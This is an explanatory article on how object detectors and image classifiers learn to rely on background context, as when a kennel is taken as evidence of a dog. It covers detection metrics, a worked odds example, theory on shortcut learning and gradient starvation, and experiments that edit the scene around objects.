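# Background cues in object detection: when vision models recognise the kennel instead of the dog

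## What an object detector does, and when background becomes a misleading cue

*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2018) defines object detection as determining whether an image contains anything from a fixed list of categories, such as people, cars or dogs, and, if it does, returning the location and extent of each instance. Robots, security cameras, self-driving cars and image search all use it. Since 2012 the field has mostly used deep neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled photographs rather than getting them from a programmer.

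Training photographs tend to show objects in their usual surroundings. If most of the dogs in a collection sit next to kennels, a network can learn to treat the kennel as a sign of a dog. Something similar probably happened when Microsoft Azure's image-tagging service reported sheep in photographs that contained none, as Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) describes.

### One photograph, from pixels to a score

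An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a garden with a dog lying in front of its kennel, the list might contain three entries labelled "dog": one around the whole animal with a score of 0.93, one around its hindquarters with 0.41, and one around a heap of blankets with 0.22.

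The user then chooses a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 leaves one dog in the garden, while 0.2 leaves three. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that this choice is the user's and gives 0.5 as an example of a fixed threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, instead tries several thresholds for each model on a validation set (images kept apart from the training and test sets) and keeps the one with the best F2 score, which penalises missed objects more than false alarms. That weighting seems right for rip currents, which carry swimmers out to sea.

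Next, the evaluator compares the surviving boxes with boxes that human annotators drew, known as the ground truth. The two almost never coincide exactly, so there has to be a rule for "close enough". The usual one is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Suppose the true box around a dog is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box moves another 50 pixels to the right, half of it still overlaps the true box, but the IoU drops to 0.33. The PASCAL VOC challenge, an annual competition that ended in 2012, required an IoU above 0.5 for a detection to count as correct (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*), and 0.5 is still a common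 threshold.

A box that is placed accurately enough and has the right label is a **true positive**. A **false positive** is a reported object that is not there, or a box too badly placed to count. A **false negative** is an object that no box matches. Under the PASCAL rules, duplicates are also false positives, so five boxes on one dog count as one true positive and four false positives. A wrong label produces two errors under the matching rule in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). If a perfectly placed box labels a dog "sheep", the box is a false positive for sheep and the unmatched dog is a false negative.

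Object detectors are scored on true positives, false positives and false negatives, but not on true negatives. Padilla, Netto and da Silva explain in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that true negatives make no sense here, because any image has an infinite number of boxes that a detector rightly leaves out. A photograph with no dog in it, such as one of an empty kennel, can therefore only count against a dog detector, which is penalised for any dog it reports and gets no credit for reporting none.

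Evaluators therefore work with two ratios. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Padilla and colleagues give an example with 15 objects in seven images, 24 detections and a lenient IoU bar of 0.3. Cutting their list at different thresholds gives this:

| Confidence threshold | Correct boxes | False positives | Missed objects | Precision | Recall |
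|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 17 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Lowering the threshold finds more objects but also lets in more false detections. **Average precision**, or AP, summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold falls. A perfect detector scores 1. The raw curve zigzags, so evaluators first smooth it by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or beyond. The score also depends on how many points on the curve are used. From the same 24 boxes, Padilla and colleagues get 0.246 when they use every point and 0.268 when they sample the curve at 11 points.

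Most papers report average precision (AP), which depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. If every score, for correct and incorrect detections alike, were a third lower on beach photographs than on garden photographs, the drop would not change AP on the beach set. But a user who had fixed the threshold at 0.5 would miss every dog whose score fell from 0.7 to 0.47.

A real detector's AP can also be a poor guide to its errors at the threshold where it is used. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) counted errors in orchard images at a very low threshold of 0.05. YOLO11n, the model that located apples most exactly, found 1,465 of 1,511 apples and returned 920 false positives. YOLOv10n found 20 fewer apples but returned only 745 false positives, which was the better balance. A change of dataset can also make one type of error more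 common than the other. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. Datasets differ in much besides background, so this result is little evidence about context itself, but it suggests examining misses and false positives separately, at a stated threshold, as well as AP.

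### Classifiers and models that answer in words

Much of the evidence about backgrounds comes from image classifiers, which label a whole image without locating anything in it. Everingham and colleagues express the difference between classification and detection as two questions: "is there a car in the image?" for classification, and "where are the cars in the image (if any)?" for detection. The label "car" is correct if a car is anywhere in the image, so a classifier can respond only to the road and still get a perfect score, as long as the test images with roads are also the ones with cars.

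A detector can rely on background less than a classifier can, because a box around the tarmac instead of the object fails the IoU test. But that test only checks the box's position and size, so the score on a well-placed box can still depend on what lies outside it. A detector can also put a dog-sized box on the dark opening of an empty kennel.

Vision-language models take an image and some text, usually a question, and answer in text. If a model is asked whether there is a dog in a picture of an empty kennel and answers "yes", it has reported a phantom dog. There is no box to check, so researchers count right and wrong answers. A result from one of these systems may not apply to another, which is easy to overlook because, as Liu and colleagues warn, researchers define words like "detection", "recognition" and "classification" differently from paper to paper.

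### What counts as context

Context here means everything in the image except the target object. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, collects much broader definitions that include the time of day, the season and the temperature. The narrower definition is enough for a single photograph, and it covers three kinds of information.

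The scene is the whole setting, such as a kitchen, a street or a beach. A lion is unlikely on a city street, even before anyone examines the object itself. Co-occurring objects are the other things in the picture, and co-occurrence is how often two things appear in the same image. Jamali and colleagues show a blurred keyboard that is hard to identify alone but easy once the monitor and mouse are in view. An object's position and size relative to its surroundings are also cues. Cars belong on the road, and a chair is not normally bigger than the person next to it.

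In 1982 the psychologist Irving Biederman and colleagues listed five relations between an object and its surroundings: it is probable in some scenes and not in others, has usual positions, has a familiar size, rests on a surface, and blocks the view of what lies behind it. Computer vision later reduced these to probability, position and size. Probability covers both the scene and the other objects in it, but the two are worth separating because an experimenter can replace a whole background or remove one object from it, and the effects may differ.

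People who build detectors have mostly treated context as helpful. Without it, a program has to check every location at every scale. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* proposed narrowing this search by using simple visual features of the whole scene. These features correlate with the objects that such scenes contain, so the method uses them to predict which objects are likely, where to look and at what scale. Jamali and colleagues also credit context with reducing both false positives and false negatives.

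They also list objects out of their usual context among the things that make detection difficult, and note that the same object appears in very different places, such as a dog in a park or in a bedroom. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) adds that, although context is popular in detector design, researchers still need to establish how it affects a given model and what limitations it brings.

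### When a useful cue turns spurious

A background cue is a feature of the context that changes a model's output for the target class. If adding a kennel to a picture raises the score for "dog", the kennel is a background cue for that model. Using the cue is not necessarily a mistake, since it improves the results where kennels and dogs tend to appear together.

Background becomes a spurious cue when it predicts the label in the training data, is not part of the object, and stops predicting the label once the setting changes. Definitions differ in which of these features they emphasise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) focuses on cause. For a car classifier, the body of the car is a robust cue, while a highway in the background is spurious however well it predicts, because the highway is not what makes the label "car" true. *Spurious Correlations in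 Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) emphasises instability, calling these correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. In its formal set-up, if an attribute such as grass appears in the training images of two classes, a model that predicts the first class from grass alone will be wrong on every grassy image of the second.

An advantage of the causal view is that we can identify the highway as a problem before it causes any errors. But this view also groups harmless cues with dangerous ones, and the practical damage depends on whether the correlation holds where people use the model. Ordinary test scores can't show whether it does. As Mucsányi and colleagues note, a model that uses only the spurious cue can do very well on test images from the same source as its training images. The literature calls this pattern shortcut learning.

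### The kennel in numbers

A small calculation shows how one cue can produce both kinds of error. The numbers and the dog-and-kennel example are hypothetical.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 mean three chances for and one against, or 75%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio: how common the evidence is when there is a dog, divided by how common it is when there is none. If the pieces of evidence are independent in each of those two cases, their ratios multiply:

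odds of a dog = prior odds × context ratio × appearance ratio

Suppose a picture is as likely to contain a dog as not, so the prior odds of a dog are 1. Suppose also that a kennel appears in 90% of pictures with a dog and 5% of those without. Seeing a kennel then multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and seeing none multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. The supposed dog's appearance, meaning its own pixels, also multiplies the odds, by 10 if it is clearly a dog and by 0.2 if it looks rather unlike one.

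| Picture | Context ratio | Appearance ratio | Odds | Probability of a dog | From appearance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at its kennel | 18 | 10 | 180 | 99% | 91% |
| Empty kennel | 18 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 78% | 17% |
| Dog on a beach | 0.105 | 10 | 1.05 | 51% | 91% |
| Empty beach | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% | 17% |

In the usual pictures, the background cue helps. The kennel's presence raises the probability of a dog from 91% to 99% when a dog is there, and its absence lowers that probability from 17% to 2% when there is no dog. The cue misleads the detector in the unusual pictures. The detector gives the empty kennel a 78% probability of containing a dog, although the appearance evidence is five to one against. The dog in plain view on the beach gets only 51%, so it would be detected at a threshold of 0.5 but missed at 0.6.

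No threshold avoids both errors, because the false detection in the empty kennel scores higher than the real dog on the beach. Any threshold strict enough to reject the first also rejects the second. Changing the prior only changes which error occurs. If only one picture in ten had a dog, the score for the empty kennel would fall to 29% and the score for the dog on the beach to 10%. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then correctly reject the kennel but clearly miss the dog, even though appearance alone would have scored that dog at 53%, above the threshold.

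The 78% is reasonable where the 90% and 5% hold, because more than three quarters of the pictures with that evidence contain a dog, perhaps one asleep at the back of the kennel. "Dog" is therefore the better guess. The figure becomes wrong when the pictures change but the ratios used to calculate it do not. Suppose the user's own photographs have a kennel in 30% of the pictures with a dog and 20% of those without. A kennel should then multiply the odds of a dog by only 1.5, and the absence of a kennel should multiply them by 0.875. With the same appearance evidence, the correct probabilities of a dog are 23% for the empty kennel and 90% for the dog on the beach.

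This calculation is much simplified. The evidence is not independent, because a kennel hides and shades the dog inside it. A neural network does not multiply these numbers as a separate step, and its confidence score need not be a true probability. Most importantly, the 18 is made up, and a real network might give a kennel a weight of 1.1. The example therefore does not show how far models depend on cues like this one, or whether people do better on the same simple scenes, with one clearly visible object against one background.

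## Why training teaches background cues, and how they reach the detector's decision

A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start as random values. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The network can learn to use any feature that reduces the loss, whether it belongs to the object or the background.

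*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted the shape. It had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance, and nothing in the training pictures showed which of the two rules the researchers wanted.

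Larger datasets do not necessarily help, since many of these correlations are natural, such as cows spending most of their time on grass. But a real dataset usually has a few exceptions, and the object itself is usually clear enough to determine the label. Most of the theory tries to explain why models often rely on the background anyway.

### How one cue slows the learning of another

Take a model that decides between "dog" and "no dog". For each picture it computes a score f, positive for a dog and negative for none, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The margin, m = y × f, is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The standard loss for this task is the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write it as:

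loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Training changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls, which is the gradient. Differentiating the loss with respect to m gives the size of the push from one picture:

push = 1 ÷ (1 + e^m)

Before the model has learned anything, m is 0 and the push is 0.5. Suppose it then learns the background cue, and the background alone supplies m = 3, which is about the kennel's weight in the earlier calculation (odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a margin of 2.9). The push drops to 0.047. The dog's ears and legs still predict the label, but the weights that would respond to them now get about a tenth of their initial push.

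A misleading background instead increases the push on the dog features. If the beach supplies m = −3 for a dog, the push from that picture is 0.95, twenty times the push from the dog at its kennel. Suppose the cue is right in 19 pictures out of 20. A model that used only the background would settle at a margin of about 3, where the one exception would push on the dog features as hard as the other 19 pictures together. Learning about the dog therefore slows down but does not stop, and half of the remaining push comes from the exceptions. If the model can get those right in another way, such as by memorising them, that half disappears without teaching it anything about dogs.

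Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation: the most frequent features starve the less frequent ones of gradient, so the network learns those more slowly. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of it for cross-entropy. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger of two features, and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

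dz₂* ÷ d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one feature lowers the final response to the other. The proof covers two classes and two slightly coupled features, with a penalty on large weights. It also assumes that the network's output is linear in its weights, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks (the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, regime).

Their experiments go beyond these assumptions. In one, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test pictures right, whereas a network trained on greyscale digits got 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time, and colour was the better guide in training. Hair colour in photographs of celebrities is a cleaner case, because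 the label depends only on the hair. A network trained to separate blond from dark hair was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on its worst group. The rarest group, blond men, made up 0.85% of the training pictures.

Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also works on the test data. Ignoring the weaker features then protects the network from overfitting to chance patterns in the training set.

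### Which feature gets ahead

Gradient starvation favours the background only if the network learns the background first. Several papers suggest that which feature a network learns first depends on how easy each feature is to learn, as well as on how well it predicts the label.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In the data it studies, two features each predict the label perfectly, but one needs a single straight piece and the other needs two. The paper proves that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, puts almost all the weight on the simpler feature. The proof uses the hinge loss, which drops to zero once the margin is large enough, so it does not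 cover the logistic loss above.

They also tested much larger networks on pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs at random then had almost no effect on their outputs, but swapping the digits scrambled them. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone. In a test on synthetic data, small networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though more complex features in the same data were always right.

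The digit is a good stand-in for a background only if backgrounds are simpler than objects. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple, which seems plausible for grass, sand and water, since colour alone does much to identify them. But a kennel has walls, a roof and a doorway, and is not obviously easier to learn than a dog. Researchers also have no agreed way to check, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what "simple" means. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the earlier reliance on semi-synthetic pictures like these to the lack of a general definition of a feature.

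*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. One thing that makes a feature available is its size in the picture. In one test, each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and both colours carried information about the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet18 classifier relied on its colour more than the statistics justified, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. Background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, so a lawn would have this advantage even if it looked complicated.

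They also proved that, when two features are equally predictive, ReLU networks are biased towards the more available one and linear networks are not. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations. The difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity the researchers study, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but little indication of its size. Their experiments are better evidence of its size, and in them the bias grew with the depth of the network. Classifiers trained on pictures of birds against land or water also coped better with the wrong background if the researchers had shrunk the background or removed its colour.

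Availability and predictivity may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the label and found that its availability rose with the correlation. A cue that is common in the training photographs would then both predict the label better and be easier to pick up.

Other recent proofs also show that training favours the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, again in the NTK regime, that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network on a task in which the true signal is a combination of two inputs and the shortcut is a simple linear feature. In this setting, the shortcut competes with the signal and eventually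 suppresses it.

### When the object alone would be enough

If the dog's appearance settles the label in every training picture, a model could bring the loss close to zero without using the background at all. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models still use it. To rule out the easy explanations, they restricted themselves to tasks with five properties:

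- The object features always determine the label.
- The distribution of object features is the same in training and testing.
- Within a class, the background has no connection with which particular object appears.
- The background takes only two values in training, such as grass and sand.
- Object and background reach the model as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

The simplest task of this kind has four sorts of picture: cows on grass, camels on sand, and a few of each animal on the other background. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, does not use the background here, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. Correlation alone therefore does not make this classifier fail.

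Classifiers learn background cues partly because real cows differ from one another. In two standard image collections, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, though they did not explain why. A classifier that uses only object features needs weights large enough for every picture. If it uses the background for pictures with the usual background, it needs object weights only for the few exceptions, and these can be much smaller. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that separate the data by a fixed margin, so it uses the background as well as the object. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

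They also put bounds on the background weight. Let r be the size of the object weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. The background weight is then between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, so if r is 0.04, it is at least 0.6. Swapping the background reduces the margin by twice that weight, or at least 1.2, so the classifier now gets a picture wrong if it had got it right with a margin of 1. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches zero.

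Training time matters too, because a real training run stops long before it reaches the max-margin classifier. In the task with four sorts of picture, the first steps change the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of pictures in which the background agrees with the label. At p = 0.9, the background weight initially grows 0.8 times as fast as the object weight. Later steps should undo this, but they are small because the loss is small by then. The ratio of the background's contribution to the object's shrinks only as 1 ÷ ln t, where t is the training time. Halving this ratio means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

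Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this statistical skew by building a balanced set of pictures, then duplicating those with the usual cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information and left the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the cue. The theorems cover only linear classifiers with a logistic or exponential loss. For those classifiers, tasks with the five properties cause failure only if at least one of the two skews is present, but Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes in deep networks and harder tasks.

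A model can memorise the exceptions, a possibility the gradient calculation left open. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each had one feature that always gave the right label, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times as large, and 298 columns of random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for the usual examples and fitted the noise in the exceptions. A photo classifier doing the same would get the one beach picture right by its particular pattern of waves.

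This seems to contradict the proof by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks are unbiased. But that proof covers only two features and assumes training on the full data distribution, so there is no sampling noise for a model to memorise. Real training sets are finite and full of incidental detail, so the result of Puli and colleagues is probably the better guide on this point.

None of these proofs or experiments involved an object detector. Their logic should carry over in part, since a detector also learns its class scores by reducing a loss. But most detectors also learn from regions that contain no object. A photograph of a dog beside its kennel supplies one box labelled "dog" and many regions labelled as background, including the kennel wall. A detector that gave every region a high "dog" score because of the kennel would get most of them wrong, so training on background regions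 should make it rely less on the scene when it separates dogs from walls. Those regions would do less to stop the kennel from raising the "dog" score of anything roughly dog-shaped, or from determining whether the detector labels an animal it has found "dog" or "sheep".

### How the surroundings get inside the box

A detector can learn these cues only if information from outside the box reaches the part of the network that scores the box, as it does in most designs.

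Many detectors use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 pixels by 3, across the image and writes the results into a grid called a feature map. The next layer does the same to that map, so each of its cells depends on a larger patch of the original image, called the cell's receptive field. Reducing the resolution between layers makes this patch grow faster. Suppose a network has eight 3-by-3 layers and halves the resolution after every second one. Neighbouring cells of the final map are then 16 pixels apart, but each has a receptive field 76 pixels wide. If a dog fills a box 64 pixels wide, the cells inside the box carry information from up to 30 pixels beyond each edge. Working detectors are often much deeper; YOLOv3, for instance, has 75 convolutional layers.

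Whether this matters depends on what the detector crops. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, distinguish three designs. R-CNN, an early detector, crops each candidate box from the photograph and processes it separately, so the only surroundings it gets are in the corners of the box that the object doesn't fill. Faster R-CNN processes the whole photograph, proposes boxes and then crops them from the feature map, which already contains information about the surroundings. YOLO predicts boxes and labels directly from the full feature map, without cropping.

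Many newer detectors and vision-language models use transformers, which can have a wide receptive field from the first layer. A transformer divides the image into patches, and each attention layer updates every patch with a weighted mixture of the others. In the standard form, the mixture covers the whole image, so a kennel in one corner can affect the representation of a dog in the opposite corner within a single layer. Training determines the weights and could bring the kennel's weight close to zero, but the design does not require this.

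### The quadrant experiment

Kayhan and van Gemert compared the three designs on images in which they controlled the correlation exactly. They arranged small pictures of clothing in a two-by-two grid. The top-left quadrant always held the target, either a pullover or a shirt, and the other three held items from eight other classes. They made 6,000 of these images, with 2,000 each for training, validation and testing, and varied the surroundings in five ways:

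- **No context:** the other three quadrants are black.
- **Uncorrelated:** random items fill them.
- **Semi-correlated:** a pullover appears with a dress, a coat and a bag with 75% probability, and with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot with 25%. For a shirt, the probabilities are reversed.
- **Fully correlated:** each target always has its own three companions, in the same places.
- **Anti-correlated:** the models train on fully correlated images, but in the test images the two sets of companions have changed places.

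Each design was a small network with two convolutional layers, trained five times. The scores are the percentage of targets labelled correctly, with the variation between runs:

| Surroundings | Crop the image | Crop the feature map | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 86.9 ± 0.7 |
| Uncorrelated | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.1 |
| Semi-correlated | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 89.3 ± 0.8 | 90.4 ± 0.5 |
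| Fully correlated | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 100 ± 0.0 |
| Anti-correlated | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The network given the cropped image scores the same throughout because it never receives the other quadrants. The other two designs are nearly perfect when the companions are reliable and almost always wrong when the companions change places. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a score near zero means that these networks' answers depended almost entirely on the companions rather than the target.

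Cropping the feature map did little to protect the network from background cues. With ordinary 2-by-2 pooling, a cell at the end of such a small network covers only about 10 by 10 pixels, so the cropped map can have contained little more than the near edges of the neighbouring clothes, but those edges were apparently enough to influence the network.

Compared with no surroundings, uncorrelated surroundings lowered the uncropped design's score by 3.2 points and that of the design that crops the feature map by 1.4, though the smaller loss is not far above the variation between runs. Clutter therefore does some harm even when there is no misleading correlation to learn, probably because 2,000 training images were too few for the networks to learn to disregard three random pictures.

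The collapse to zero makes sense because following the companions was the best policy on the training data. Pullovers and shirts are hard to tell apart in these pictures, and the target alone supported an accuracy of only about 88%, while the companions were right every time. There were also no exceptions to push against this policy, whereas in the gradient calculation the exceptions were one picture in twenty and supplied half the push. In the semi-correlated condition, which is closer to ordinary photographs, the surroundings added only 1.2 points for the cropped map and 3.5 for the uncropped design. Kayhan and van Gemert did not report how those networks performed when the companions changed places, which would have been the more informative test.

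The experiment also leaves out much of what a detector does. The target is always in the same place, the cropping designs are given its true position, and the score is accuracy on two classes instead of average precision. Every image contains a target, so the results apply to mislabelled objects but not to false detections, such as a dog reported in an empty kennel.

We can't tell from theory how large the effect is on real photographs. The theorems take as given how strongly a cue predicts the label, how many exceptions there are and how easily the network can learn the object. These differ from class to class and are hard to estimate from a collection of street scenes or holiday pictures. A detector might miss 2% of dogs on beaches or 40%, and either would be consistent with everything above. The direct way to measure the effect is to change the scene around a real object and run the detector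 again.

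## Experiments that change the scene around an object

Researchers can look for background cues by comparing photographs that contain a suspected cue with photographs that don't. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* did this with a YOLOv8 detector trained on six kinds of emergency vehicle, including fire engines and tow trucks. It used four test sets of 43 photographs each, all with the same mix of vehicles. The detector found 34 of the 54 vehicles (63%) in the ordinary set, 40 of 48 (83%) when every photograph contained a building, and 25 of 45 (56%) when every photograph contained a person.

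They concluded that buildings help this detector. That is possible, but the sets contain different photographs, and vehicles near buildings may also be larger, closer or less crowded. The 20-point gap is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 8.5 points even if every vehicle counts as an independent trial. The fourth set, with both a building and a person in every photograph, scored only 66%, which is odd if buildings help that much.

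A fairer test shows the detector the same vehicle with and without the building, which requires editing the photograph. Researchers have erased neighbouring objects, moved an object into another picture, and replaced the whole background. All of these edits leave traces that can disturb a detector, whatever the new scene contains.

### Erasing the neighbours

In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) edited photographs from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories. For each category, they copied a 5,000-photograph validation set and painted every object of that category flat grey, except where it overlapped an object of another category. They then ran Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 on all 80 copies and recorded how much of its AP each category kept. They averaged AP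 over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so more exact boxes also raise the score.

These are some of the results for Faster R-CNN:

| Category | AP on the original photographs | AP kept with people painted grey | AP kept with the object itself painted grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | 0.305 | 34.8% | at least 91% |
| Toothbrush | 0.149 | 48.6% | 59.8% |
| Skis | 0.200 | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| Frisbee | 0.601 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
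| Motorcycle | 0.416 | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 0.637 | 97.6% | 8.8% |

The 91% figure for snowboards is inferred. Nemes and Jordan list only the three edits that changed each category's AP most. For snowboards, the third was painting out skateboards, which left 91.4% of the AP, so painting out the snowboards themselves must have changed it less. YOLOv2 also lost more AP when people were painted grey than when the objects themselves were. It kept 60.0% of its AP for snowboards when people were painted grey and 87.7% when the snowboards were. For toothbrushes, the corresponding figures were 22.1% and 58.0%.

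Most categories depended little on the objects around them. For nine of the ten categories that Faster R-CNN detected best, including bears, zebras and buses, painting out any other category changed AP by less than 3%; the exception was the frisbee. The categories that depended most on context were largely the same for both detectors, and many are small or thin things that people hold or stand on. Knives depended more on dining tables than on people. The appearance of a small object, such as a toothbrush a few pixels wide, must be weak evidence of what it is, so these results fit the earlier calculation, in which context matters most when such evidence is weak.

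Grey paint removes an object's colour and texture but leaves its outline, and a grey snowboard under someone's feet still looks much like a snowboard. Stop signs, which have a distinctive outline, kept 57.5% of their AP when painted grey. The experiment therefore compares the effect of a person's colour and texture with that of a snowboard's, and does not show that Faster R-CNN detects snowboards mainly by looking at people. Removing people altogether might hurt detection more than the table suggests, because a grey person still has a human outline. It might also hurt detection less, because a large grey patch beside a snowboard is itself unusual in a photograph.

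AP also doesn't distinguish between missed snowboards and false detections, and it can change for reasons unrelated to how well a detector recognises an object. Painting out laptops raised YOLOv2's AP for keyboards to 109.4% of its original value, apparently because it removed cases where annotators had been inconsistent about whether a laptop's keyboard is a separate object.

Kayhan and van Gemert, whose quadrant experiment showed that small networks rely almost entirely on context, also hid either the objects or the backgrounds in COCO photographs. YOLO did better when the objects were hidden than when the backgrounds were. This looks like stronger evidence of dependence on context than the grey snowboard result, but YOLO may have done worse without backgrounds partly because its training set contained no photographs like that.

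### Moving an object into another picture

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into another that showed a living room. They moved the elephant around the room and ran a strong version of Faster R-CNN on each picture. In several positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed the label of another object from chair to couch.

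They repeated this with random pairs of photographs and five detectors, moving the pasted object ten pixels at a time, which gives about a thousand versions of a typical picture. In one picture of hot dogs, a detector identified a pasted keyboard with high confidence but labelled a hot dog partly covered by the keyboard as a sandwich and a doughnut. The researchers ranked their results by how many new classes appeared, so these examples show that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

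To estimate how often a pasted object changes the detection of other objects, they moved one across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes from the original picture with boxes of the same class from the edited one and averaged the overlaps, with lost or extra boxes lowering the score. A position counted as affected if this average fell below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object affected 20.6% of positions, but only 4.5% when it covered none of the original objects. With a threshold of 0.99, which counts even tiny shifts of a box, the figures were 75.6% and 22.4%. Much of the disturbance therefore came from blocking the view. These figures cover only the objects that were already in the picture. They gave no figure for how often the pasted object itself goes undetected, which is the question for a dog on a beach.

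A pasted object can change the detection of distant objects without the detector using any knowledge of which things belong together. Many detectors end with non-maximum suppression, a step that deletes boxes overlapping a higher-scoring box. If the pasted object removes one high-scoring box, a box that would have been deleted can remain and cause another to be deleted. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such chain reactions explain some of the remote effects.

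"The Elephant in the Room" also raises the most obvious objection to its method, that pasted objects have abrupt edges of a kind that rarely occurs in photographs. The mismatch between an elephant and a living room doesn't explain all the errors either, since copying an object to another place in the same photograph caused similar ones. But context does seem to have caused some of those errors. When a copied cow's foot landed near a television, the detector labelled it a remote control, and it labelled the partly hidden base of a plant near someone's hand a handbag or a cup.

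The clearest test of where the interference comes from used a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When the researchers also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label changed to "cat". When they then replaced the black area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". Background both inside and outside the box could therefore change the class, as the receptive fields of such networks would allow. However, this test used only one cat, and its black and noise backgrounds were not real scenes.

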